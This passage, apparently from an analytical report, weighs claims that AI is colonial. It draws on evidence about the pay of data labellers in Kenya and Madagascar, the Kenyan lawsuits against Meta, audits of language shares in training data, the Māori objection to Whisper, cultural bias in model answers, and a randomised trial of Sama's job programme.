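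The study also contains no evidence that French owners steer Madagascar's government, as Nkrumah's definition of neocolonialism requires. The tax exemptions suit foreign firms, but many countries offer something similar, and a government may choose to do so freely. The fieldwork began before ChatGPT existed, and the tasks in the study, such as outlining people in video images and correcting the output of invoice software, are not specific to generative AI.

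Some of this work replaces AI instead of training it. According to WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, a European company sent footage from its "smart" cameras to people in Madagascar, who earned about 100 euros a month watching it and doing what the software supposedly did.

### Pay compared with local and foreign wages

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but Perrigo reports that the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. OpenAI's junior labellers, who read descriptions of child abuse all day, took home slightly less. Their figure is after tax, while minimum wages normally apply before tax, so they earned about as much as the lowest-paid receptionists.

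Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended its pay by arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets", as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre recounts. The argument has some merit, because a foreign firm that paid several times the going rate could draw nurses and teachers into labelling. But under the OpenAI contract, wages could have risen substantially without reaching that level. Doubling a take-home wage of $1.44 an hour would have added about 12% to the hourly rate OpenAI paid, ignoring tax. The labellers would still have earned less than twice the minimum wage for a receptionist.

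Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that the Facebook moderators suing Meta in Nairobi allege that moderators in Kenya get about $2.20 an hour, while those in other countries get $18 to $20. Lower prices in Nairobi explain only part of this gap. If everything there cost a third of the American price, $2.20 would buy what $6.60 buys in the United States.

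Le Ludec and colleagues call the pay in Madagascar tiny even by local standards, but the data workers earned roughly twice the median wage found in a survey of workers at formal companies there. That survey, by the investment firm Investisseurs et Partenaires, put the median at 55 euros a month, up from 32 euros before the workers took the job. The two studies may cover different years, however, and the data workers are unusually well educated, so a fair comparison would be with other graduates in Antananarivo. *Export processing zones in Madagascar*, a textile-era study by Cling, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, found that wages in the tax-free zones matched those in other formal jobs, other things being equal, and that labour standards were above average.

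Pay can also be much higher for a time. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* describes a Kenyan who joined the online platform Remotasks in 2020 and at first earned $10 to $20 an hour. He worked eight hours a day for CloudFactory, a data-work company, and another eight for Remotasks, then quit CloudFactory because Remotasks paid much more.

| Workers | Pay | Local comparison | Comparison with a rich country |
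|---|---|---|---|
| Junior text labellers for OpenAI, Kenya | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax | Receptionist's minimum of $1.52 | US federal minimum of $7.25 |
| Facebook moderators, Kenya | About $2.20 an hour, as they allege | Above the receptionist's minimum of 2021 to 2022 | $18 to $20 for moderators abroad, as they allege |
| Data workers, Madagascar | 96 to 126 euros a month | Median of 55 euros in some formal companies | French minimum of about 1,350 euros after deductions in 2023 |
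| One early Remotasks worker, Kenya | $10 to $20 an hour | Far above his CloudFactory pay | Above the US federal minimum |

Comparing pay with foreign wages shows how much a client saves, while comparing it with local wages shows whether a worker gains by taking the job. On pay alone, most of these jobs look like ordinary outsourcing, with wages near or somewhat above the local rate. The main complaint about the Kenyan work is that people were paid an ordinary wage to handle unusually disturbing material. An employer can offer those terms when workers have few other job offers, whatever the reason for the shortage.

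### Who takes part in the studies

People who feel harmed have more reason to join a union, talk to a journalist or go to court, so studies that recruit participants through unions and lawsuits tend to overstate how common the harm is. Publicity adds to this bias by making aggrieved workers easier for researchers to find. The Columbia Journalism Review credits Perrigo's earlier article on Facebook moderators with leading to a lawsuit and a successful union vote.

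Secrecy may also lead the samples to understate harm. Sama's staff signed confidentiality agreements, and in March 2026, according to court documents that Muthoni describes, a manager told them not to comment to the press. Workers who need the job may keep quiet about bad conditions. The available samples could therefore exaggerate harm among former staff while missing some of it among current staff.

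A small sample of organised workers is most useful for identifying the companies in a supply chain. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre summarises a study by the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.io, a Swiss nonprofit, in which five union members requested information about their work. The research traced connections to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Five people cannot show how common bad conditions are, but a document that names a client is good evidence of the connection regardless of who asked for it. Meta has said that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions".

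*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) uses data requests of this kind, desk research and a questionnaire to map where the industry operates and what the work is like. It is openly a project on the workers' behalf and aims to counter the "systematic erasure" of their labour. It cites only two comparable mapping efforts, the French-Malagasy research and a project on the United States, which are a small base for statements about a worldwide workforce.

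Ethnographers can reduce the selection problem by watching an ordinary workplace, although managers still decide whether to let them in. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) is a study of two outsourcing centres in India that label data for AI developers. Managers there counted nearly everything, including tasks, hours, errors and each annotator's performance, which gave clients more authority over how people did the work. This supports the complaint that people far from the annotators make the decisions. It is weaker evidence of colonialism, because call centres and warehouses in rich countries also manage workers by targets.

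Latin America's best-known case is the Venezuelan labelling work that Hao described in 2022. Venezuela is a former Spanish colony, but its economic collapse made labour so cheap, and no tie with Spain played the role that the French language plays in Madagascar. *Data workers and AI* also lists Nepal with Indonesia, the Philippines, India and Bangladesh among the countries that produce most of the data. Nepal was never a colony, so its inclusion suggests that low wages alone can attract data work, though the list gives no figures for how much work each country gets.

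Conditions also differ within a single company. The Kenyan who moved to Remotasks recalled that CloudFactory's regular employees had insurance, pensions and maternity leave, while freelancers earned nothing when they were ill. A single survey average for "data workers" would hide that difference.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

The most detailed allegations about data work are in two lawsuits against Meta and its contractors. They concern moderation of Facebook posts, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots, but they involve Sama and similar material. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated posts for Sama in Nairobi, filed the first against Sama and Meta in May 2022. His claims include human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. He also alleges that misleading job advertisements drew people to Nairobi without warning them what they would see.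 Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 a judge of the Employment and Labour Relations Court refused to remove Meta from the suit. The judge accepted that Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there, as Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. The ruling matters for any company that works through contractors, because if the courts could not hear cases against that company, workers could sue only the local firm.

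Meanwhile, Meta had closed the Nairobi moderation hub, eliminating more than 200 jobs. In March 2023, 183 moderators filed a second suit, alleging unfair dismissal and claiming that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Early in the case, a judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. In June, the court ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care. Mediation failed later that year, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December, the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

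In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop both cases. Meta turned to the Supreme Court, but a judge refused to suspend the proceedings in the meantime, as Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports. The court postponed its next rulings, which were due in February 2026. In April it ordered a Meta executive and several people who had given evidence for Sama and the safety authorities to appear for cross-examination. According to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), the combined case covers 187 former moderators as well as Motaung and had no hearing date yet.

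After more than four years, the courts have decided where the workers can sue and whom, but not whether the main allegations are true. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny them and say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health. In December 2024 the moderators' side filed medical reports in which a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. Those diagnosed had chosen to sue, and a diagnosis supports their claim. But the hub's closure cut only a little over 200 jobs, so if most of the plaintiffs held those jobs, they made up a large share of the workforce.

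A suit from 2026 is closer to generative AI. Thirty former Sama workers say they labelled images, audio and video for Meta's AI, including sexual material and recordings from its Ray-Ban smart glasses. They want 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings in compensation and a ruling that their confidentiality agreements are void. One worker, identified in court papers as MAE, says Sama made staff redundant after news of the project leaked, but when Sama announced 1,108 job losses in Nairobi that April, it attributed them to Meta ending the contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work and failed. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called in November for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing.

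The Kenyan government's reaction matters more to the colonial claim than the working conditions do. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal problem to President William Ruto. According to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*, Ruto said the same at a public meeting and added that he had promised to change the law. Clause 10 of the resulting bill would make local outsourcing firms solely liable for workers' claims, so workers could no longer hold a client such as Meta responsible. A group of workers has challenged the clause in court.

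An American firm asked Kenya's president for protection from a suit in Kenyan courts, and he promised a new law. Of the evidence on data work, this comes closest to meeting Nkrumah's test. The firm had leverage even without making a threat, because a few American companies account for much of Kenya's large-scale digital work, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre noted after the April layoffs.

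The bill may have a more ordinary explanation. Its supporters say it would keep Kenya competitive and bring jobs, and politicians in rich countries also change laws to please large employers. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, describes a government "hungry for outsourcing jobs", which suggests that it had its own reasons to side with the company. Kenya's courts have also repeatedly ruled against Meta on jurisdiction, including in a separate case about hate speech, and a government under firm outside control would probably not leave them free to do so. Atieno and colleagues found at least 12 publicly documented dealings between Kenya and large technology companies since 2023, but the terms of many are secret, which makes it harder to tell how much influence each side had.

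Nearly 100 African technology workers asked President Biden in an open letter to ensure that a trade partnership between Kenya and the United States would oblige American companies to obey international law. *We need jobs*, by Foxglove, the British nonprofit that organised the letter and supports the lawsuits, summarises the workers' position as wanting jobs "but not at any cost". Their demand for better terms does not require the companies to leave.

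### From cheap labelling to expert work

AI developers increasingly need answers from people who know more than the model does, such as doctors who can correct a difficult diagnosis. Improved models can also do more of the simple labelling, like saying whether a picture contains a bicycle. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would expand tenfold its team of specialists in subjects such as science, finance and medicine. According to an article from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Sama has advertised a tool as reducing human labelling effort by 80%.

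Such announcements are weak evidence about the whole market, since the companies have an interest in presenting their systems as automatic. The same article describes Zhang Na, who labels data in a rural county in north-western China, and argues for scepticism about the industry's promise to automate such work away. The smart-glasses project in Nairobi also shows that Meta was still buying low-paid labelling in 2026. New products bring new material that existing models handle badly, such as video filmed from the wearer's point of view. The job losses at Sama followed the end of one client's contract and are not clear evidence of automation.

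If the shift continues, critics will need to revise their claim that the industry depends on underpaid workers in former colonies, because it will describe a smaller part of the industry. Many of the people who train the most advanced models will be well-paid professionals in the United States and Europe, whom it would be odd to call colonial subjects. The harm to Kenya would then be lost work, as Adams fears, rather than exploitation, and the 1,108 people whom Sama laid off may consider that worse.

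Muldoon and Wu could still argue that the shift confirms their account, because the best jobs would again go to rich countries and the worst would stay elsewhere or disappear. Developers might also just be looking for scarce skills, which are more common where there are more universities and hospitals. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing specialists doing the same task. If a Kenyan cardiologist and an American one correct the same model's answers equally well, the outsourcing explanation predicts that developers will prefer the Kenyan if she charges less. If they pass her over, or pay her less even when her earnings at home match the American's, the colonial explanation gains support.

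## Audits of training data and of what models say

Researchers can examine two of the five claims without access to a company's staff or offices. They can trace the contents of training datasets to their sources to see whose material companies take. They can also ask a model many questions and check whether its answers tend to favour one culture.

### How researchers trace text, speech and video

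AI companies rarely disclose everything that went into their leading models, so auditors mostly study public datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined 3,916 of them, dating from 1990 to 2024, for *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Details about a dataset's licence or source often get lost as people copy and repackage it, so the auditors traced each dataset by hand through code repositories, websites and papers to the original material. They recorded each dataset's languages and licence, its source's terms of use and the organisations that had made it, and assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters.

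Organisations in North America and Europe made the datasets that hold 93% of the text, 61% of the speech and 60% of the video. Organisations in Africa and South America account for less than 0.2% of each. The Gini coefficient, which would be 1 if a single country contributed everything, was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. The datasets covered more than 600 languages by 2024, but none of these coefficients had fallen significantly since 2013.

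These shares measure who made the datasets, but the colonial claim is about the people whose words are in them. If a university in California transcribed Kenyan radio and published the result, the audit would count it as American. A high Western share could therefore accompany a great deal of extraction or none. The text figures also cover only the datasets that developers use for further training, not the raw web pages from which a model first learns.

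The findings on permission are more direct. YouTube supplies 69% of the speech and 71% of the video. Only 25% of the text datasets have a licence that forbids commercial use, but 99.8% of the text has at least one source that restricts it. For speech the figures are 33% and 78%. The restrictions mainly protect companies. Much of the restricted text is output from models made by OpenAI and other companies, whose terms forbid customers to use it to build rival systems. YouTube's terms bar outsiders from crawling the site but give Google broad rights to use what people upload. The audit is good evidence that dataset licences omit restrictions set by the sources, but much weaker evidence on whether the people in the recordings consented.

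### Which languages and regions fill the web

Raw web text usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly publishes copies of part of the web. Common Crawl explains that its language detector is applied only to ordinary web pages, recognises 160 languages and counts each page under its main one. In the July 2026 crawl, English accounted for 40.6% of the pages, Turkish 1.3%, Persian 0.7% and Arabic 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares each language's share of the March crawl with estimates of how many people speak it, including as a second language.

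| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | More than 1,500 | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |

Basque and Tamil have the same share of pages, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. The detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Tamil, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The Basque Country is much richer than Tamil Nadu, and wealth seems to predict these figures better than colonial history does. Thai and Indonesian, for example, have about the same number of pages per speaker, even though Thailand was never a colony and Indonesia was a Dutch one.

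The Philippines offers better evidence for the colonial explanation. Tagalog has few pages for its 80 million speakers because much of the Philippine web is in English, which became established there under American rule. Those pages count as English, so a language's share of the data can be much smaller than its speakers' contribution.

Common Crawl's regional counts miss many pages because they rely on the country code at the end of a web address, such as .ke for Kenya. In 2026, European codes had 29.7% of pages, Asian codes 8.9%, South American codes 3.0% and African codes 0.6%. Another 45% of pages were on .com and .net, which don't indicate a location, so a Nigerian newspaper with a .com address isn't counted as African. The share on African codes has grown from 0.2% in 2014 but is still far below Africa's share of the world's people, which is nearly a fifth.

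English's share of websites fell from 63.6% in January 2022 to 49.6% in February 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. The change is smaller in the datasets that developers download. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) covers about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. English made up 57% of the volume, compared with 18% of the world's speakers. English-only datasets accounted for 79% of all downloads to date but 68% of those in November 2025. Most of the difference went to multilingual datasets that include English, so the share of downloads for datasets with any English fell only from 91% to 88%.

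Speech data depends less on wealth, because volunteers and public projects can record it deliberately. *WorldSpeech* (2026) lists the largest previous open collection for each language. English had 44,659 hours, Kinyarwanda 2,002, Esperanto 1,441, Mandarin 427 and Arabic 92. Most of these collections, though not the English one, come from Common Voice, where volunteers donate recordings. India has gone further with *VAANI* (2026), which typically gathered about 200 hours of speech in each district and has 14,868 hours of Hindi. A similar effort for web text at Common Crawl is still tiny. Vaughan, an engineer there, reported that 67 people had helped add some 4,700 web addresses in languages other than English.

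When a language has little text online, a government may have written a noticeable share of that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a public collection of web text for training models. It was 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen and 6.8% for Khmer, but only 0.2% for Chinese. Most Uyghur speakers live under Chinese rule. If Chinese outlets wrote most of the Uyghur state-media pages, a model trained on them would learn the language partly from the state that keeps Uyghurs under surveillance. That would be closer to colonialism in the strict sense than anything an American company does to the language.

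### Whisper and the Māori recordings

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech and translates it into English. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, according to Chandran (2023) in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station that had built its own speech recogniser, objected through its language technology project, Papa Reo.

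In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) called it ground-breaking that a single model could transcribe many languages. But they also asked where OpenAI had found its Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to make something new from the data and release the result for anyone to use (quoted in Willison, 2023). Open release usually reduces dependence on a supplier, but for Te Hiku it worsened the loss of control, because anyone could now build products on Māori speech without asking Māori.

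Te Hiku had collected its own data very differently, first explaining the project to elders and recording them at the station. Elders alone could not supply enough speech, so the station ran a public campaign, Kōrero Māori. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, about 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. A "kaitiakitanga" licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, reserves the recordings for the benefit of Māori people. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that contributors keep ownership of their data and that the licence forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance.

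In the slide presentation *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) advised other communities to start a radio station but not to keep their data on "free" platforms like YouTube or Facebook. He also explained that Te Hiku had to build its own models because large technology companies saw no money in Māori and so did not yet care about it. A few months after complaining that companies neglected the language, Mahelona complained that they were taking it. Both complaints were reasonable, because OpenAI had included Māori without consulting the people who were working to revive it.

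The evidence about consent is strong, since Te Hiku could describe exactly how it had asked people, while OpenAI had used audio from the web. The evidence of damage is weaker, because copying left Te Hiku's archive intact and the station could go on improving its own tool. Te Hiku feared that outsiders would profit from the language, or spread mistakes in it, before Māori had a say.

### Exclusion and extraction

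Critics of AI often object both to the taking of data and to what models leave out. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* quotes Nick Couldry, who calls taking the data "a deeply colonial act". It also points out that models miss many Indigenous traditions because people pass them on by word of mouth.

The audits support the charge of exclusion much better than the charge of extraction. If so few web pages come from African addresses, African writing is unlikely to be a large part of what makes the leading models valuable. Leaving out a continent may well harm it, but it is hard to describe that as taking its resources. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told a conference that "there is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data" (Harley 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). That is true of a Māori speech recogniser, but hard to reconcile with the language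 shares if applied to ChatGPT.

A critic can reply that the audits divide by the wrong total. They measure how much of a dataset comes from one language, but a small community may care more about how much of its own material the dataset contains:

representation = hours of the language in the dataset ÷ all hours in the dataset

capture = hours of the language in the dataset ÷ all hours of the language online

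Te reo Māori made up 0.2% of Whisper's training data. Nobody knows what share of the Māori speech online this represents, because nobody has counted the total. But Te Hiku's archive, which covers more than 30 years, contains around 1,000 hours, fewer than the 1,381 hours of Māori that OpenAI reported in the training data. If OpenAI's count is right, Whisper probably captured a large part of what was available. A community can therefore lose control of most of what it has put online even when that material makes up a tiny share of a dataset.

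The reply doesn't work for many of the smallest languages, because they have almost nothing online for a company to take. *ABAQUS* (2026) scored 8,168 languages by the resources that exist for them. Of the languages in the lowest class of an older ranking, 12% had no resources and another 41% had only documentation, such as grammars and dictionaries. Common Crawl's language detector can't identify thousands of languages, so developers who sort pages by language may mislabel or discard whatever text these languages have. Capture is probably highest for languages like Māori or Icelandic, which have enough material online for software to recognise them but so little that a company could copy most of it.

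Companies take material from a platform wherever the uploader lives, so they may capture just as much of what English speakers post. American video makers have sued OpenAI and Nvidia for training on their work. But speakers of a small language have more to lose, because a recording of a Māori elder may be one of very few, while an English speaker's holiday video is one of millions. Ownership also differs. A Māori interviewee named Shedlock told The Spinoff that information about a family or tribe belongs to it collectively. On that view, one relative who uploads it cannot consent for everyone else.

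So the reply holds for some languages but not others. Where it holds, the colonial comparison is fairly strong, because assimilation policies helped to make fluent Māori speakers rare. A company could improve representation by adding more Māori recordings, but without the community's agreement it would also increase capture.

### Comparing a model's answers with the World Values Survey

Evidence that companies take data doesn't show that their products spread one culture. To test that, researchers often use the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people in more than 100 countries about religion, family, trust and politics. The researchers put the same questions to a model many times, turn the answers into numbers and compare the averages with each country's. In its simplest form, the distance between the model and country c is:

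distance(c) = √ Σₖ (mₖ − sₖ,c)²

Here mₖ is the model's average answer to question k, and sₖ,c is the average answer in country c. The model's answers most resemble those from the country with the smallest distance.

The best-known comparison of this kind, by Atari and colleagues, tested early GPT models. Mollema (2025) recounts in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* that the models' answers were closest to those of a group that included the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Atari and colleagues also tested thinking style by asking which two of three words belong together. Given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", one person may pair bread with lettuce because both are foods, while another may pair bread with oven because ovens bake bread. People in rich Western countries tend to pair words by category, as ChatGPT did, while people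 elsewhere more often choose the practical connection.

The amount of data is part of the explanation. *Rebranding Empire in the Age of Generative AI* (Divya Lakshmi S, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which the quantity of digital text in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o reflected a society's values. Error rates were more than five times higher for languages with little text than for those with a lot. The rest of the variation had other sources, which could include OpenAI's choices in later training. Both studies tested models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they are evidence about early generative AI, not current chatbots.

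Newer models won't fix another problem with the method, which is that a national average represents a culture poorly, especially in a country with as many languages and religions as India. A model that matched the Indian average exactly might resemble very few Indians. A perfect match isn't always desirable, either. Where most people believe that a wife must obey her husband, a model could match them perfectly only by agreeing. Some country also has to come out closest, so the result means little unless the model is much nearer to one group than to the rest. A model's answers can also change when the user writes in another language, mentions where she lives or asks an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

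Chinese models differ from American ones on at least some political subjects. When reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, it refused to answer. Mollema counts this as cultural erasure, but it is more simply political censorship. A survey about trust or family would not detect it, since a Chinese model trained on the same English-heavy web as an American one could give similar answers and still refuse to discuss a dissident. Researchers have to give models from both countries the same survey in the same languages to find out whether their values also differ.

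### The gap between languages in 2026 models

Multilingual tests of knowledge are often translated from English. MMLU-ProX, for example, offers a translated general knowledge test in 29 languages, so a model can pass in one of them while knowing little about the places where people speak it. MultiLoKo has questions about local matters in 31 languages, which is closer to what concerns critics of cultural bias. In an early example of poor local knowledge, GPT models questioned in languages other than English sometimes named Thanksgiving as a national holiday in countries that don't celebrate it.

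The newest broad comparison measures models' command of the language itself. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the translation company RWS, tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026, including several Chinese ones. Each model translated the same English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three AI judges from different companies then scored from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning had survived. The judges compared English with English, so their scores didn't depend on their own command of languages such as Fijian. Human linguists gave similar scores on a sample of 300 translations.

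Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88 and French 0.87, compared with 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Maltese, the main exception, has only 0.003% of the pages but scored about 0.74, probably because the European Union translates its official documents into Maltese.

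The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34 between the oldest and newest models in the test. The average for ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the high-resource average rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the low-resource group. High scores had little room to rise, and the trend compares different models at different dates, but neither point easily explains an improvement this large in two years. The share of Common Crawl pages with African addresses hardly changed over the same period, so a language's small share of the web does not determine how well future models will handle it.

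Models can improve in a language without better reflecting its speakers' culture. For example, a model could translate Quechua perfectly and still give advice about marriage based on Californian norms. Price is another barrier, since companies usually charge by the token and their software splits some scripts into many more tokens than others. For Tigrinya and Khmer, Burkert and colleagues found that the Mistral and NVIDIA systems used 10 to 13 times as many tokens per character as for English. Google's used at most 3.4 times as many, so much of the extra cost comes from a design choice that companies could change.

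### Which country has smarter people?

For *The silicon gaze*, a 2026 study from the universities of Oxford and Kentucky, the geographers Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. They had the model choose between two countries, states, cities or neighbourhoods and reply with only the name. The 311 topics ranged from matters of taste, such as where people are more beautiful, to measurable questions, such as which country has the fastest-growing technology sector. The researchers chose the small model because in trials its answers differed from those of the full GPT-4o by less than 3%, at a twentieth of the cost.

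ChatGPT systematically favoured richer, Western places, according to Kerche and Graham's (2026) summary of the results, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*. Kerche and colleagues identify five types of bias: availability, pattern, averaging, trope and proxy. Availability bias, for instance, arises because the model has seen far more text about some places than others. They conclude that bias is built into generative AI and that better data alone would not remove it.

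The huge number of queries makes it very unlikely that the pattern is an accident, but the forced choice limits what we can conclude from it. A chatbot asked in an ordinary conversation whether Germans are smarter than Brazilians can say that the question makes no sense, but the audit didn't allow that answer. A single forced answer also hides how strong the preference is, because a slight lean towards Germany and an overwhelming one both produce the word "Germany". Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses ambiguity and nuance. It is useful for finding associations inside the model, but it doesn't show how often users encounter them. The study also appeared in 2026 but tested a model from 2024.

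Earlier audits used questions with correct answers, which avoids part of this problem. *The silicon gaze* cites WorldBench, a 2024 project that found models less accurate about poorer countries, especially those in sub-Saharan Africa. Another 2024 study asked models about exact coordinates as well as place names. The models rated residents of richer places higher on likeability and intelligence, although the researchers had expected random answers because there are no facts to draw on.

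Similar biases appear within the United States. Researchers from Oxford and Kentucky compared 91 American cities with more than 250,000 people and found that ChatGPT often favoured San Francisco, for instance as innovative and forward-thinking, according to Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026). A 2024 study of environmental justice found that ChatGPT was less likely to give detailed answers about rural and poorer counties. Wealth and online coverage can explain the bias both within the United States and between countries without colonialism, although colonial history helps to explain why some countries are poor and have little written about them. Comparing former colonies with equally poor countries that were never colonised would isolate a colonial bias only if both groups also had similar amounts of text online.

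### Whether generative AI can erase concepts

Mollema makes the most ambitious claim about model output. In the 2025 article, he argues that generative AI can cause "generative hermeneutical erasure", the gradual loss of concepts people once used to make sense of their lives. His main example, which he calls hypothetical, concerns the Akan people of Ghana, who use the word *okra* for what gives life to the body and *ntoro* for a spiritual inheritance that a father passes to his children. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, how fatherhood shapes children, and two similar questions. He reports that no answer drew on the Akan concepts.

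The argument has four steps:

1. Models learn mostly from Western text.
2. By default, they therefore answer with Western concepts, even though they can define others on request.
3. As more people take their questions to chatbots, they come to think in the terms of the answers.
4. Concepts that people no longer use fall out of the culture, and with them goes the ability to describe certain experiences.

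To show what such a loss would mean, Mollema points to the years before the term "sexual harassment" existed, when women found it hard to explain what was wrong with how men treated them. He calls the process "epistemic colonization", though only "quasi-metaphorically".

The language shares support the first step. The value surveys and Mollema's own questions support the second, at least for older models. But a few questions from a user who doesn't mention Ghana are a weak test, because English speakers who ask what gives life to the body mostly want a biological answer, as would many Ghanaians. A better test would ask the questions in Twi, an Akan language, or have the user say she is asking about her own family. If ChatGPT still left out *ntoro*, Mollema's case would be much stronger.

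These audits examine models, so they can't test the last two steps, which are about people. A Ghanaian student might read ChatGPT's account of fatherhood and find it foreign, or use it for homework and go on talking about *ntoro* at home. Teachers in missionary schools could punish children for using the wrong words, whereas a chatbot's users can ignore it or ask again. But people consult a chatbot willingly and often, which may make its influence harder to notice. Researchers could interview Twi speakers every few years and record whether heavy chatbot users explain family life differently from other people of the same age and education. There is already some experimental evidence on the third step, from a study in which Indian and American writers worked with an AI's suggestions.

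## Randomised experiments with workers and users

Fieldwork and audits describe how people work and what models produce, but they can't show what the same people would have earned or written without the job or the tool. Randomised experiments estimate this by choosing at random who is offered the job or tool and comparing them with those who aren't. If the groups later differ by a large amount, the offer is probably the cause.

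### The Sama trial in Nairobi

In 2017, more than four years before its workers began labelling violent text for OpenAI, Sama let economists randomise places on its free ten-day course in basic digital skills and job searching for low-income young people. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 applicants. A control group of 281 could not take the course for a year or two. Another 286 took it but could not apply for jobs at Sama. The other 548 took the course and received a referral to Sama, though they still had to pass its interviews. Those it hired did work such as tagging images and building datasets for clients including Google and Walmart.

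The table gives the results measured about two and a half years after enrolment. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals based on the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of training alone | Effect of training with a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (shillings) | 13,440 | +2,033 (−1,400 to +5,500) | +4,973 (+2,000 to +7,900) |
| Unemployment | 30% | −0.8 points (−8.7 to +7.1) | −10.4 points (−17.2 to −3.6) |
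| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 (−3.8 to +5.2) | +6.0 (+2.2 to +9.9) |

Training with a referral raised earnings by 37%, though the true effect could plausibly be from 15% to 59%. The gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. Much of the overall gain came from more people having work and from longer hours, since average hourly earnings rose by only about 12%. The referral group also rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, they had about 59% more savings than the control group.

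Training alone had no clear effect. After about 16 months, people trained without a referral were, if anything, doing slightly worse than the control group. Atkin and colleagues suspect that the course raised their hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one. By the end, these trainees were hardly more likely than the control group to work in the digital sector. The skills were apparently worth most to people whom Sama would hire, and relying on one main buyer for their skills weakens workers' bargaining position.

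The effect of adding the referral to the training is less certain. The two trained groups differed clearly in unemployment, but the difference in their earnings was only borderline significant (p = 0.081). Covid also affects this comparison, because about a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya imposed restrictions in March 2020, when Sama's staff could work from home and many other people lost income. In the interviews before the restrictions, the referral group earned 27% more than the control group, and its lead over the training-only group was small enough to be due to chance.

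Attrition is a minor problem in the final survey. About 85% of the control group answered, as did a similar share of the referral group and about 79% of the training-only group. Attrition was much worse in the 16-month survey, when the referral group's response rate was 29 percentage points below the control group's. The researchers say this was because people with jobs were hard to reach during working hours. If so, the earlier survey missed many of the people who had gained most and probably understated the benefit.

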